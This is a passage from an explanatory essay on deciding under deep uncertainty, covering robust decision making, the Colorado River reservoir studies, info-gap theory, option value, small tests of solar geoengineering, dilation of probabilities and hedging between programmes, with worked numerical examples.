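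The tax and subsidy together could do better than the tax alone if buyers had different preferences and either the new technology became much more productive at scale or buyers learned about it by adopting it. The last step was to search the combinations left out for counterexamples. The result describes when each policy works but does not predict which of those conditions will hold. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing is meant to improve decisions without first improving predictions.

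### A staged programme

Suppose the running example has a second uncertainty. People may come to rely on the programme and drop other precautions. If the programme works, nobody needs those precautions, but if it fails, dropping them makes the failure worse. The table shows how many points of risk each plan removes, compared with doing nothing:

| | Works, precautions kept | Works, precautions dropped | Fails, precautions kept | Fails, precautions dropped | Largest regret |
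|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | +2 | +2 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Staged programme with a stopping rule | +1.2 | +1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1 |

A plan's regret in a given future is the number of points by which it falls short of the best plan for that future. The full programme's largest regret is 3 points, when it fails and people have dropped their precautions. The largest regret from doing nothing is 2 points, when the programme would have worked. The staged programme is the most robust by this measure because its regret is never more than 1 point, although it is not the best plan in any of the four futures.

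Scenario discovery could have suggested the staged programme to someone who had considered only the full one. The full programme does harm in two futures, which are the only two in which it fails. The condition "people drop precautions" is less useful for identifying them, because it holds in only one of the two and also in a future where the programme does well. Designers should therefore concentrate on limiting the damage from failure, as a stopping rule does. With thousands of futures, a computer has to search for a simple condition that covers most of those in which a plan does badly and few of those in which it does well. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, did this for water planning in California. In *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (Lempert, Groves and colleagues, 2006), this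 search comes before the comparison of trade-offs, so planners already know a plan's weaknesses when they weigh the cost of protecting against them.

Other measures of robustness would favour other plans:

| Measure | Full programme | Do nothing | Staged programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Worst result | −3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Futures with a gain of at least 1.5 points | 2 | 0 | 0 |
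| Futures with a loss of no more than 0.5 points | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The staged programme has the best average, but doing nothing has the best worst case. A funder who considers any gain below 1.5 points too small to matter should prefer the full programme. One who mainly wants to avoid losing more than half a point could choose either the staged programme or doing nothing.

The choice also depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose there is a fifth future in which the danger is so urgent that the full programme removes 5 points of risk and the staged one only 1. The staged programme's maximum regret rises to 4, and the full programme becomes the most robust. Or suppose that in the fifth future even a small first stage provokes a rival, so that either programme adds 2.5 points of risk. Doing nothing then has the smallest maximum regret. Because this measure ignores probability, either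 future changes the answer however unlikely it is, so somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and has been in drought since 2000. Its managers face a problem like the funder's, because their remedy also does harm. Delivering less water protects the reservoirs but hurts the cities and farms that receive less, and large cuts would prove unnecessary if wet years returned.

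The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, used robust decision making in a 2012 study with the seven states that share the river. Analysts combined many possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. Under existing management, Lake Mead, one of the two main reservoirs, was likely to run too low if two things happened: the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought brought the average below 13 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land a foot deep.)

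The analysts then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, desalination and the reuse of wastewater. If the river's supply declined, the two most reliable packages cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Another that put more weight on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected Lake Mead less well. The states and the bureau went on to develop the measures they were least likely to regret.

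The method was applied more broadly when the rules for running Lake Mead and the other main reservoir, Lake Powell, were about to expire. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), the draft study tested each plan in 1,200 futures, made by combining 400 sequences of river flow with three sets of starting levels for the reservoirs. A plan's robustness was the percentage of futures in which it met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month through 2060.

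An algorithm then searched for the measure of river flow that best separated success from failure. One plan, called Supply Driven, ties releases from Lake Powell to recent river flow. It was likely to let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if any ten-year period averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so the plan will probably fail to keep the lake above 3,500 feet unless the future is wetter than the recent past. People who disagree about the future climate can all use this result, because each can judge how likely such a drought is.

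The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) compared six options and warned that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. In August 2026 the government adopted a ten-year framework instead of a fixed plan. Under the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), officials expect to issue new operating rules every two years until 2036, with cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to Arizona, California and Nevada. The department's stated reasons are the drought, the failure of the old rules to protect the reservoirs, and the states' failure to agree on new ones. It describes the tests as a method of analysis but doesn't list them among its reasons, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced the choice.

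### Plans that change course

The two-year rules resemble *adaptive pathways*, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013. Planners work out when each measure would stop being good enough, for example how far the sea would have to rise before a dike no longer protected a town. They then map the measures that could follow it and agree on signals that will trigger a change of course. A signal has to come early enough to leave time to build the next measure.

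Later work on the 2012 Colorado study produced a map of this kind. In one pathway, managers would find an extra 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030 through new supplies or lower demand. If the evidence by then pointed to a severe decline in the river, they would aim for more than 3.6 million in the following decade. Triggers that prompted action sooner prevented more failures but made the cost harder to predict.

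Signals can also come too late. In one simulated future, the river began a severe decline after 2020. A planner who gave this a 25% chance in 2012, and correctly revised that figure after each decade's flows, was still not certain of it by 2040. Another built-in adjustment, which Popper and colleagues suggest for climate policy, is a "safety valve" that would ensure emissions fall without the reductions becoming too expensive.

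The staged programme depends on its signal as well. If nobody notices that the first stage is failing, or nobody is willing to stop it, the staged programme becomes the full one and could add 3 points of risk instead of 0.4. If the stopping rule works with probability s, the expected regret in that future is

0.4s + 3(1 − s)

This is below 2, the largest regret from doing nothing, if s is above about 38%. A funder should therefore ask who will have the authority to stop the programme and what they would lose by stopping it. The 1976 swine flu campaign stopped, but the president's personal backing had made stopping it harder.

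### Searching outwards from a best guess

*Info-gap theory*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong a best guess could be before a plan stopped being good enough. The analyst sets a requirement for the plan, then considers wider and wider ranges around the guess. The plan's robustness is the largest distance α for which the plan meets the requirement at every value within α of the guess.

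The original running example had a benefit of 2 points, a harm of 1, and a best guess of 60% for the chance of success. If the funder requires only that the programme not raise the expected risk, that chance can fall to 1/3, so the robustness is about 27 percentage points. If the funder requires an expected gain of at least 0.2 points, the chance can fall only to 40%, and the robustness is 20 percentage points. The general approach is to decide what result would be good enough, then choose the option that would produce it under the widest set of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this *robust satisficing*.

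The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, when the best guess is likely to be poor, yet it is used to examine only values near that guess. If the best guess were 30% instead of 60%, the programme would fail the first requirement at the guess itself, so it would have no robustness. The rival programme considered earlier, which removes 2 points if the first approach is wrong and adds 3 if it is right, has no robustness at a guess of 60% but a robustness of 10 percentage points at 30%. Both guesses lie within the range the evidence allowed, so the evidence doesn't settle which programme is more robust.

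Defenders of info-gap theory reply that the ranges around the guess can widen without limit, but a plan's score depends only on how wide they get before the plan first fails. A programme that would do slight harm if its chance of success were below 1/3 gets the same score as one that would be disastrous in that case. Info-gap theory is most useful when the guess is fairly good and the question is how much error a plan can tolerate, as with an engineer's estimate of the load on a bridge.

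### Whether counting futures makes them equally likely

Robust decision making avoids Sniedovich's objection by sampling the whole range of futures, but it then has to define "most futures". Saying that a plan succeeds in 60% of futures, with each future counted once, is mathematically the same as giving every future an equal probability and calculating a 60% chance of success. This equivalence is awkward because the method is designed for people who have no probabilities to use. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged the equivalence for their own measure of robustness in 1972.

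It also makes the answer depend on how analysts divide up the possibilities, as it did with the colour of the book. The full programme gains at least 1.5 points in two of the four futures. If an analyst splits the first future into three similar ones, the programme gains that much in four of six, although nothing about the world has changed.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) shows how many such choices go into a real sample. Half of the 400 flow sequences came from three existing sets. An algorithm filled gaps by choosing the other half to be as different as possible from those already in the sample, rather than in proportion to their likelihood. Analysts had also removed 996 of 5,600 candidate sequences because they seemed too wet to be credible. Including more wet sequences would probably have raised every plan's score for keeping the reservoirs full.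 The bureau stresses that its percentages are not likelihoods and serve mainly to rank the plans. But if one plan does better in wet futures and another in dry ones, the ranking can depend on the sample too.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible defence for analysts who test plans against a set of probability assignments instead of a set of futures. Perhaps no single assignment in the set is correct, because the evidence supports only the set as a whole. Analysts could then count the assignments on which a plan does well without treating each as equally likely to be true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether this defence succeeds, partly because the method's developers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The defence is also much less plausible for futures, since exactly one of them will happen.

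The largest regret doesn't have this problem, because splitting a future into several copies leaves it unchanged, but it can let one extreme future determine which plan is chosen. A better approach is to leave the probabilities open and work out which ones would favour each plan. If people are equally likely to keep or drop their precautions, the staged programme has the highest expected gain whenever the chance of the programme working is between about 21% and 65%. That covers most of the range from 20% to 70%, and a funder can work this out without counting futures. Robalino and Lempert did a similar analysis of their climate policies. They found that combining the tax and subsidy was preferable if there was at least a moderate probability both of severe climate damage and of an economy that departed from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

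### Good enough in most futures, or best in most

One could also choose the plan that is best in the most futures. Martin Starr proposed a similar rule in the 1960s that counts probability assignments instead of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this approach to an election in which each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing to one in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. In the first kind of election, similar candidates can split the vote, and similar plans can do the same. The full programme and doing nothing are each best in two of the four futures. Suppose we add a near-copy of the full programme that does slightly better in the second future and slightly worse in the first. Each version is now best in only one future, so doing nothing comes out ahead with two.

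Counting the futures in which a plan is good enough prevents this, as long as the standard is fixed. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as small regret, which depends on what other plans are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold, especially for catastrophes. They argue that the Earth becoming uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it.

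But a fixed threshold, unlike regret, can't distinguish between plans that all miss it. If no plan can keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in a very dry future, a plan that misses by one foot scores the same as one that misses by a hundred. The choice of plan may matter most in these futures. Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that another voting method, with no threshold, might be better than either of the two they compare.

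Researchers have studied how people use these tools, but there is still little evidence about whether the tools lead to better long-term results, because the policies take decades to play out.

### When the model leaves out the harm

If a model leaves out the way a plan could backfire, running it across more futures won't reveal the harm and can give false reassurance. Officials in 1976 could have simulated a million combinations of pandemic severity and vaccine effectiveness without any of them including Guillain-Barré syndrome. Similarly, a model that left out the rival who reacts to a small first stage would make the staged programme look more robust than doing nothing, however finely it varied everything else.

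The cycle of revision helps to some extent. RAND's researchers encourage participants to suggest new plans and futures between rounds, and a pre-mortem could supply some. Outside critics can help too. When the draft Colorado study appeared in January 2026, Aspen Journalism reported that some experts thought its flow estimates failed to allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. The sample did include dry futures. In about a tenth of the 400 flow sequences, the river averaged less than 11 million acre-feet a year, compared with 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. Analysts can settle this kind of dispute by adding drier sequences, because river flow is already in the model, but it is much harder to add a cause of harm that nobody has thought of.

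Plans that do well across the known futures may also be more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but are not sure they would endorse it. The argument seems most plausible for plans that people can stop, because a stopping rule can work even if nobody understands what has gone wrong, provided it tracks the outcome that matters and not just the expected side effects. The heart trial's investigators discovered an unexplained danger because they were counting deaths. But a programme against a catastrophe that has never happened cannot wait for the catastrophe, so its stopping rule has to rely on warning signs that somebody thought of in advance.

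## Waiting, studying and keeping options open

A funder who doubts whether a programme would help can study the question before deciding. Whether that is wise depends on how likely the study is to change the decision and on what happens in the meantime.

### What it is worth to learn the sign

In the running example, the programme has a 60% chance of success, a benefit of 2 points if it works and a harm of 1 if it doesn't. Running it at once has an expected gain of 0.8 points. A funder who could find out in advance whether it would work would run it only if it did, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns something first. Here, perfect knowledge is worth 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 points, so no study of whether the programme would work can be worth more than that.

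Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the programme works, and the funder acts only on a favourable result. There is a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance that the funder runs a programme that works, and a 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% chance of running one that backfires. The expected gain is

0.48 × 2 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.88 points

The study is therefore worth 0.08 points, a fifth of the value of perfect knowledge. A study that was right only 75% of the time would be worth nothing, because after an unfavourable result the programme would still have a 1/3 chance of working. That is the break-even probability, so the funder would lose nothing by running the programme anyway.

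Waiting also delays any benefit from the programme. If the delay shrinks all the programme's effects, good and bad, by the same proportion, the 80% study is worth waiting for only when that proportion is less than about 9%. For example, suppose the 10% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over ten years and the programme affects the risk only once it has started. It is then worth waiting up to about eleven months for this study, or forty months for a perfect one.

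### Starting in order to learn

The funder could instead start the programme, watch it and stop if it is failing. If this limits the harm to a fifth of what it would have been, the expected gain is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.12 points

That is nearly as good as perfect knowledge, and it involves no delay. It also helps a funder who can say only that the chance of success is between 20% and 70%. The break-even probability falls from 1/3 to 0.2 / 2.2, or about 9%, which is below the whole range. The expected gain is now between +0.24 and +1.34 points, so starting the programme beats doing nothing across that range, whereas committing to the full programme does so only when the chance of success is above 1/3.

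This result assumes that the funder detects failure early and that stopping ends the harm. If the funder never detects failure in time, the expected gain falls back to 0.8. If stopping does a further 0.8 points of harm, a failing programme does 1 point of harm whether or not the funder stops it, so the option to stop is worthless. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the funder mistakenly stopped one in ten working programmes before they had done any good, the expected gain would fall to 1.00.

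### Irreversible choices

Economists developed the theory behind these calculations by studying land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed choices that people cannot undo, such as developing a wilderness. Suppose a resort in a wild valley would earn 1 unit in its first years. After that, it would be worth either +5 or −3, with equal probability, depending on how much people come to value the valley. They will learn which before the later years begin.

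- Building now is worth 1 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.
- Waiting, and building later only if it is worthwhile, is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

An analyst who replaced the uncertain later value with its average, +1, would conclude that waiting was worth only 1 and build at once. The missing 1.5 units are the *option value* of waiting, which environmental economists often call quasi-option value. If B stands for the later value of the resort, then

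option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning B, and the second is what they can expect if they choose before. The first is never smaller than the second, so option value is never negative. The 0.4 points in the running example is the option value.

Acting now can be better than waiting even when the option value is positive. If the resort earned 2 units in its first years, building now would be worth 3 and waiting would still be worth 2.5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, trace a dispute among economists to confusion between the option value and the overall advantage of waiting. They point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed people should avoid every irreversible act. Irreversibility reduces the benefit of acting now, and one then weighs that smaller benefit against the costs.

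Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investment. A firm that can build a factory at a cost it could never recover is like the holder of a call option, which gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, so the firm should build only if the factory is worth enough to make up for losing it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two theories are formally equivalent. Postponing a choice is valuable only if you will learn something in the meantime, and that information is useless if you can no longer choose.

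In these models, people face one or two all-or-nothing choices. When they can choose how much to build, expecting to learn more later is not always a reason to build less now, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it is a reason in more cases than economists had recognised.

The models also assume that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*. Under *dependent learning*, people learn only by acting, which strengthens the case for doing at least a little. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast. But biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann think learning about the development of wild land is usually independent, because the uncertainty concerns what development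 would destroy. When learning is dependent, the important question is how much one has to do before learning anything useful.

### When delay is irreversible too

The resort example assumes that waiting does no permanent damage, but waiting to deal with a growing danger may. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But the owners of power stations and factories cannot recover the money they spend on equipment to cut emissions, which is a reason to wait until the damage is better understood.

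*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses the tension between two possible regrets. People who polluted freely will regret it if the pollution is permanent and the damage turns out to be worse than expected, while people who installed pollution-control equipment will regret it if the equipment is permanent and the damage turns out to be smaller than expected.

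Several economists have tried to find out which effect is larger for climate change. As Pindyck recounts, Charles Kolstad added learning to a standard model of the climate and the economy and found that only the irreversibility of the equipment mattered. Warming was slow enough in the model that people could always make up for early emissions by cutting a little more later. Pindyck's own models also favoured waiting, but they allowed only a single, permanent cut in emissions. Governments would have less reason to wait if they could tighten or relax the policy later, because they would be committing to less.

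Those models left out catastrophes. Harry Clarke and William Reed included one in 1994. They found that if the chance of catastrophe is the same however much people pollute, cutting emissions gives no protection against it and people should pollute more now. If the chance rises steeply enough with the amount of pollution already in the air, they should pollute less now. The case for waiting can therefore reverse depending on whether the delay itself adds to the danger, which a funder can ask about any grave risk.

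### What a small test of solar geoengineering can show

Solar geoengineering raises all of these problems at once. In its most studied form, aircraft would release sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight. Volcanic eruptions can cool the planet in the same way. Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the world was about 0.5°C cooler the following year. But the Asian monsoon also weakened and the ozone layer thinned. In climate models, releasing a quarter of that amount every year lowers the global temperature but reduces summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could leave more than 2 billion people there short of food or water.

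A cautious government might want to try a small dose of sulphur first. Some climate scientists objected in 2010 that this would reveal very little. One of their two reasons was that new sulphur released into an existing cloud makes its particles grow, and larger particles reflect less sunlight for their weight. A brief release into clean air can test the nozzles but not this growth, which determines how much sulphur the world would need.

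The second reason is that weather hides small effects. Suppose that chance moves the global average temperature up or down by about 0.1°C from year to year, that the years are independent, and that scientists know exactly what the temperature would otherwise have been. To detect a cooling of d degrees at two standard errors, they would need

(0.2 / d)² years

A cooling of 0.1°C would take four years to detect, 0.05°C would take 16 years, and 0.02°C would take a century. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 each released 1.5 to 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and nobody could distinguish their effect on the climate from ordinary weather. Rainfall in a single region varies much more than global temperature, so harm to one country's harvests would take even longer to detect.

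Nobody can close off part of the atmosphere for a geoengineering experiment. Martin Bunzl, a philosopher quoted in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, contrasts this with medicine, where doctors can test a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can We Test Geoengineering?*, replied that deployment below full scale could test the climate's response within a decade. They used a climate model to work out how long a test would need to run at different strengths. The two sides disagree less about the physics than they seem to. A decade of partial deployment might well reveal how much the planet cools, but it would also affect everyone on Earth, which is why the critics said a useful test would be more than a test.

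### The danger of stopping suddenly

Reflecting sunlight does not remove greenhouse gases, so the warming it offsets can return. If particles released by aircraft offset 1°C of warming for several decades and the flights suddenly stopped, the particles would fall out of the air within a year or two and much of that warming would follow quickly. Ecosystems and farmers would have less time to adapt than if nobody had cooled the planet. Governments could avoid most of this by phasing out the flights slowly, but a war or an economic collapse might make that impossible. Companies and workers who depended on the flights would also lobby to continue them.

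Both assumptions behind the figure of 1.12 points are therefore in trouble, and fixing one makes the other worse:

| | Would failure show early? | Would stopping end the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief release from a balloon | Only problems with equipment and chemistry | Yes |
| Partial deployment for a decade | Perhaps for global temperature, probably not for local rainfall | Mostly, if the cooling is small |
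| Full deployment | Only after years | No, unless people phase it out slowly |

The smallest test hardly affects the climate, so it is easy to stop but can reveal little about the climate.

Unforeseen effects are likely as well. Steele and Stefánsson use solar geoengineering as their main example of *anticipated awareness growth*, which means expecting to discover possibilities you cannot yet describe. They argue that people can learn to recognise when such discoveries are likely, and can reasonably take this into account when planning. Someone who expects surprises has more reason to prefer a course they can change later.

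### Whether research weakens emission cuts

Laboratory work and computer models carry none of the physical dangers of intervening, but they might still backfire if people feel protected and cut emissions less. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist interviewed in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), says scientists long avoided the subject partly because people saw it as a way to deter emissions cuts.

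Experiments on individuals give mixed evidence for this fear. In 2016 Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz reported an experiment in which more than 650 people in Germany could pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had first learned about putting particles in the stratosphere offset more, apparently because the idea alarmed them. But in an American experiment published in 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues told people about a different technology, removing carbon dioxide from the air. This made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for emission cuts.

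These results may differ because people worry more when a remedy frightens them and less when it reassures them. If so, the German result might not last once research made solar geoengineering look safer. Neither experiment tested governments or oil companies, whose decisions matter far more than an individual's offsets and which may have their own reasons to welcome an excuse for delay.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

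Opposition to research has weakened in the last few years. Hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for it, but in October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). One reason is that the United Nations now accepts that the world will miss its 1.5°C warming target. A month before the summit, a leading scientist argued that solar geoengineering was a serious option, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). But if unforeseen effects are likely, it is only somewhat reassuring that no showstopper is known.

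In May 2025, the British research agency ARIA announced the first 21 projects in its £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. Five included plans for small outdoor experiments. One would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon and bring them back, to find out how the material changes there. This experiment is about as reversible as outdoor research can be. It could rule out an unsuitable material but could not show how the material would affect the monsoon.

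Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that after six decades of papers nobody can say whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly. Gruener's organisation has therefore published a list of 45 research activities, chosen by working backwards from the decision about whether to use it. This approach fits the arithmetic of the 75% study, in which research that could not change the decision would add nothing. Gruener also insists that the research should add to spending on emission cuts, not replace it.

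Research is useful only if decision-makers pay attention to it. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies of how governments might negotiate over cooling the planet. Strategic rivalry and national sovereignty tended to matter more than the climate, and the negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. If there is only an even chance that governments would use the results, the research is worth half as much as if they were certain to use them, but any damage it does to emission cuts happens either way.

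However, avoiding research does not guarantee that nobody will use sunlight-reflecting technology. ARIA warns that a government or a private company might go ahead alone. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Public research looks much better if the alternative is that someone eventually cools the planet without knowing the side effects than if the alternative is that everyone abstains. On these grounds, the case for small, public experiments seems fairly strong. It is much weaker for a decade of partial deployment, which would already expose people to some of the harms it was meant to measure.

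### When free information does harm

In this section so far, learning has been worthwhile unless it took too much time or money. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can never lower the expected result of someone who has a single probability assignment, updates it correctly and maximises expected value. Such a person can always ignore the information and do what they would have done anyway. The proof uses the same inequality that makes option value non-negative.

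The theorem can fail for someone with a set of probabilities. Suppose the funder is sure that the programme has a 60% chance of working, but knows almost nothing about a free study, which could be right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. (A study can be right less than half the time if people misread what it measures, as they may with counts of near misses.) If the result is favourable, the chance that the programme works becomes

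0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4(1 − a))

where a is the study's accuracy. This runs from 14% to 93%. An unfavourable result gives the same range, with the ends swapped. The funder started with an exact 60% and will end up with a very wide range whatever the study finds, which philosophers call *dilation*.

Before the study, the programme has an expected gain of 0.8 points. Afterwards, the expected gain is between −0.57 and +1.79, so a funder who judges by the worst case would cancel the programme. That funder would give up to 0.8 points to avoid seeing the study, even though it is free. Under maximality, the funder may either run or cancel the programme after the study. A funder could avoid the problem by deciding in advance to ignore the result, if they can keep to that decision.

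Some philosophers take examples like this as evidence against using sets of probabilities. Such examples are also a reason to find out how reliable a study is before relying on it. A funder who knew that the study was right at least 75% of the time could safely look at the result. Running the programme after a favourable result and cancelling it after an unfavourable one would have an expected gain of at least 0.8 points, which is the expected gain from running it without the study.

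### Saving money, research and building capacity

People who cannot judge the total consequences of their actions might still hope to help their successors do so. They could save money, do research, or recruit others who share their values, and leave the choice of projects to people who know more. Altruists call this *capacity building*. DiGiovanni, whose argument from unawareness would make nearly all actions incomparable, thinks the argument applies to capacity building too.

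The more ambitious kind includes building movements, gaining political influence and trying to make civilisation wiser. DiGiovanni objects that nobody can foresee the long chain of events that will determine how much power a set of values keeps in the distant future. Efforts to increase that power can also do damage in the meantime. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democracy, but it might also make it more likely that someone builds an AI nobody can control.

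DiGiovanni argues that even saving money and doing private research, which seem safer, may have bad effects, though they could also help future altruists find better projects. Others might follow a saver's example and fail to fund something urgent. Someone who spends an evening thinking about which projects are robust, instead of about ethics, might become attached to a worse project. DiGiovanni thinks these side effects look trivial because we give too much weight to the consequences we intend and imagine that our future selves will carry out our present aims perfectly.

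*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a reply from the 2026 forum debate, finds this hard to believe. It argues that learning occasionally goes wrong in every field, yet people in other fields are right to expect it to help. If we can stop being clueless about some class of actions, steps towards doing so should sometimes be better than acting at random. Our future selves will differ from us, but perhaps not enough to make the comparison impossible. The reply concedes that the answer is less obvious than it first seemed, because gaining real knowledge always takes resources and dilation can make new information unwelcome.

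The evening of reading may be a case of simple cluelessness. Resting instead could also change which projects someone favours, and there seems to be no more reason to expect a bad change from reading than from resting. A large fund that announces it will wait is different, because its example gives others a specific reason to delay. DiGiovanni's worry therefore seems stronger for conspicuous saving and movement building than for quiet study. The worry is weaker still for someone who wants to reduce a single risk, since they can sometimes check whether earlier research led to better decisions.

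### Agents that never learn

dan.pandori's essay *The Learning Trap* (2026), which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote and dan.pandori checked, uses a simulation to test what is lost by not acting. Agents choose 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. About half the interventions are harmful, and an agent learns about one only by trying it.

An agent with a single probability assignment gained about 661 units on average. An agent with a set of probabilities, which picked at random among the options that maximality permits, gained about 670, which is not a meaningful difference. A third agent had the same set but took the safe option unless an intervention looked good even in the worst case. It did not act in any of 300 runs, so it learned nothing and gained nothing. In the essay's version without any feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a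 coin.

DiGiovanni objected that the unawareness argument never recommended inaction, since it gives no impartial reason to favour doing nothing either. DiGiovanni also argued that learning about some new considerations is not enough, since whether an intervention does more good than harm may depend on others that remain undiscovered, and that exploring helps only if enough time remains to use what one learns, which nobody knows. In reply, dan.pandori accepted the first point and said the remaining disagreement was over two factual questions, how clueless we are and how hard it is to become less so.

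The simulation also makes experimenting unusually safe. A harmful intervention does a little damage each time an agent tries it, and the harm ends when the agent stops using it. The agents can't study an intervention without trying it, so the cautious one has no way to learn. A funder who can pay for an independent study doesn't have this problem, and has good reason to pay for one before trying anything if the first attempt might set off a catastrophe.

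## Combining interventions and coordinating with others

Two programmes that might each backfire can be safe together if they backfire under different conditions. Suppose a funder is torn between two views of how a danger works and can spend a fixed budget on programme A, programme B or a mixture. These are the effects compared with doing nothing:

| | First view is right | Second view is right |
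|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | +3 | −2 |
| Everything on B | −1 | +3 |
| Half on each | +1 | +0.5 |

Neither programme alone is better than doing nothing on both views, but an equal split is. If A gets a share a of the money, the result is 4a − 1 on the first view and 3 − 5a on the second, so any share between 25% and 60% is positive on both. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B (a mixed action) would have the same expected values as the equal split, but would leave the funder with a single programme that might do harm.

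*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) recommends this kind of hedging to people who can't settle on one probability assignment. St Jules thinks consequentialists should never choose an option if another is better on some plausible view and worse on none, and in this case that rules out doing nothing.

Splitting resources between two programmes like these cannot hedge against harms that are too large. A split can be positive on both views only if the product of the gains exceeds the product of the losses, as it does here (3 × 3 against 2 × 1). If A lost 5 on the second view and B lost 2 on the first, the product of the losses would be 10, and every split would do harm on at least one view.

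### What a hedge takes for granted

The table adds the effects of A and B together, but programmes can interfere with each other. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a hypothetical case in which one group wants to start a popular movement for AI rights and another wants to lobby Congress. Both groups think that doing both at once would be worse than a patient technical approach. If interference between A and B lowered the value of the equal split by 1 unit, the split would yield 0 on the first view and −0.5 on the second.

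Each intervention's effect also has to grow in proportion to its funding. If A achieved nothing with less than 60% of the budget, no split would be positive on both views.

Finally, hedging works only if the two views cover the possibilities that matter. Suppose that on a third view A and B each do 1 unit of harm, perhaps because both draw attention to a weapon. Every split between them then does 1 unit of harm too. Hedging protects only against harms the programmes don't share, and some harms nobody has thought of may be shared. A commenter on St Jules's essay, guneyulasturker, could not think of any intervention that was definitely positive in the long term and suggested replacing the numbers with question marks. St Jules answered that the essay's example assumed only that each intervention was good for some group identifiable in advance. Hedging is therefore easier to defend for a single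 risk than for total consequences.

Another commenter, Pagw, tried to work out a real hedge. Saving a child from malaria may harm farmed animals, because the child may grow up to eat meat. Pagw assumed, pessimistically, that each life saved adds 60 years of life and keeps ten more animals on farms throughout, or 600 animal-years. One charity's campaigns moved hens from battery cages to better housing at a rate of about 10 hen-years per dollar, and Pagw guessed that each hen-year was as good as preventing a tenth of an animal-year on a farm. Offsetting one saved life would then cost 600 / (10 × 0.1) = $600, about a fifth of the cost of saving the child. St Jules liked the approach but worried that the campaigns might harm hens, since more of them die on cage-free farms, so it was also uncertain whether the hedge would do more good than harm.

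### Better than nothing, but not better than the rivals

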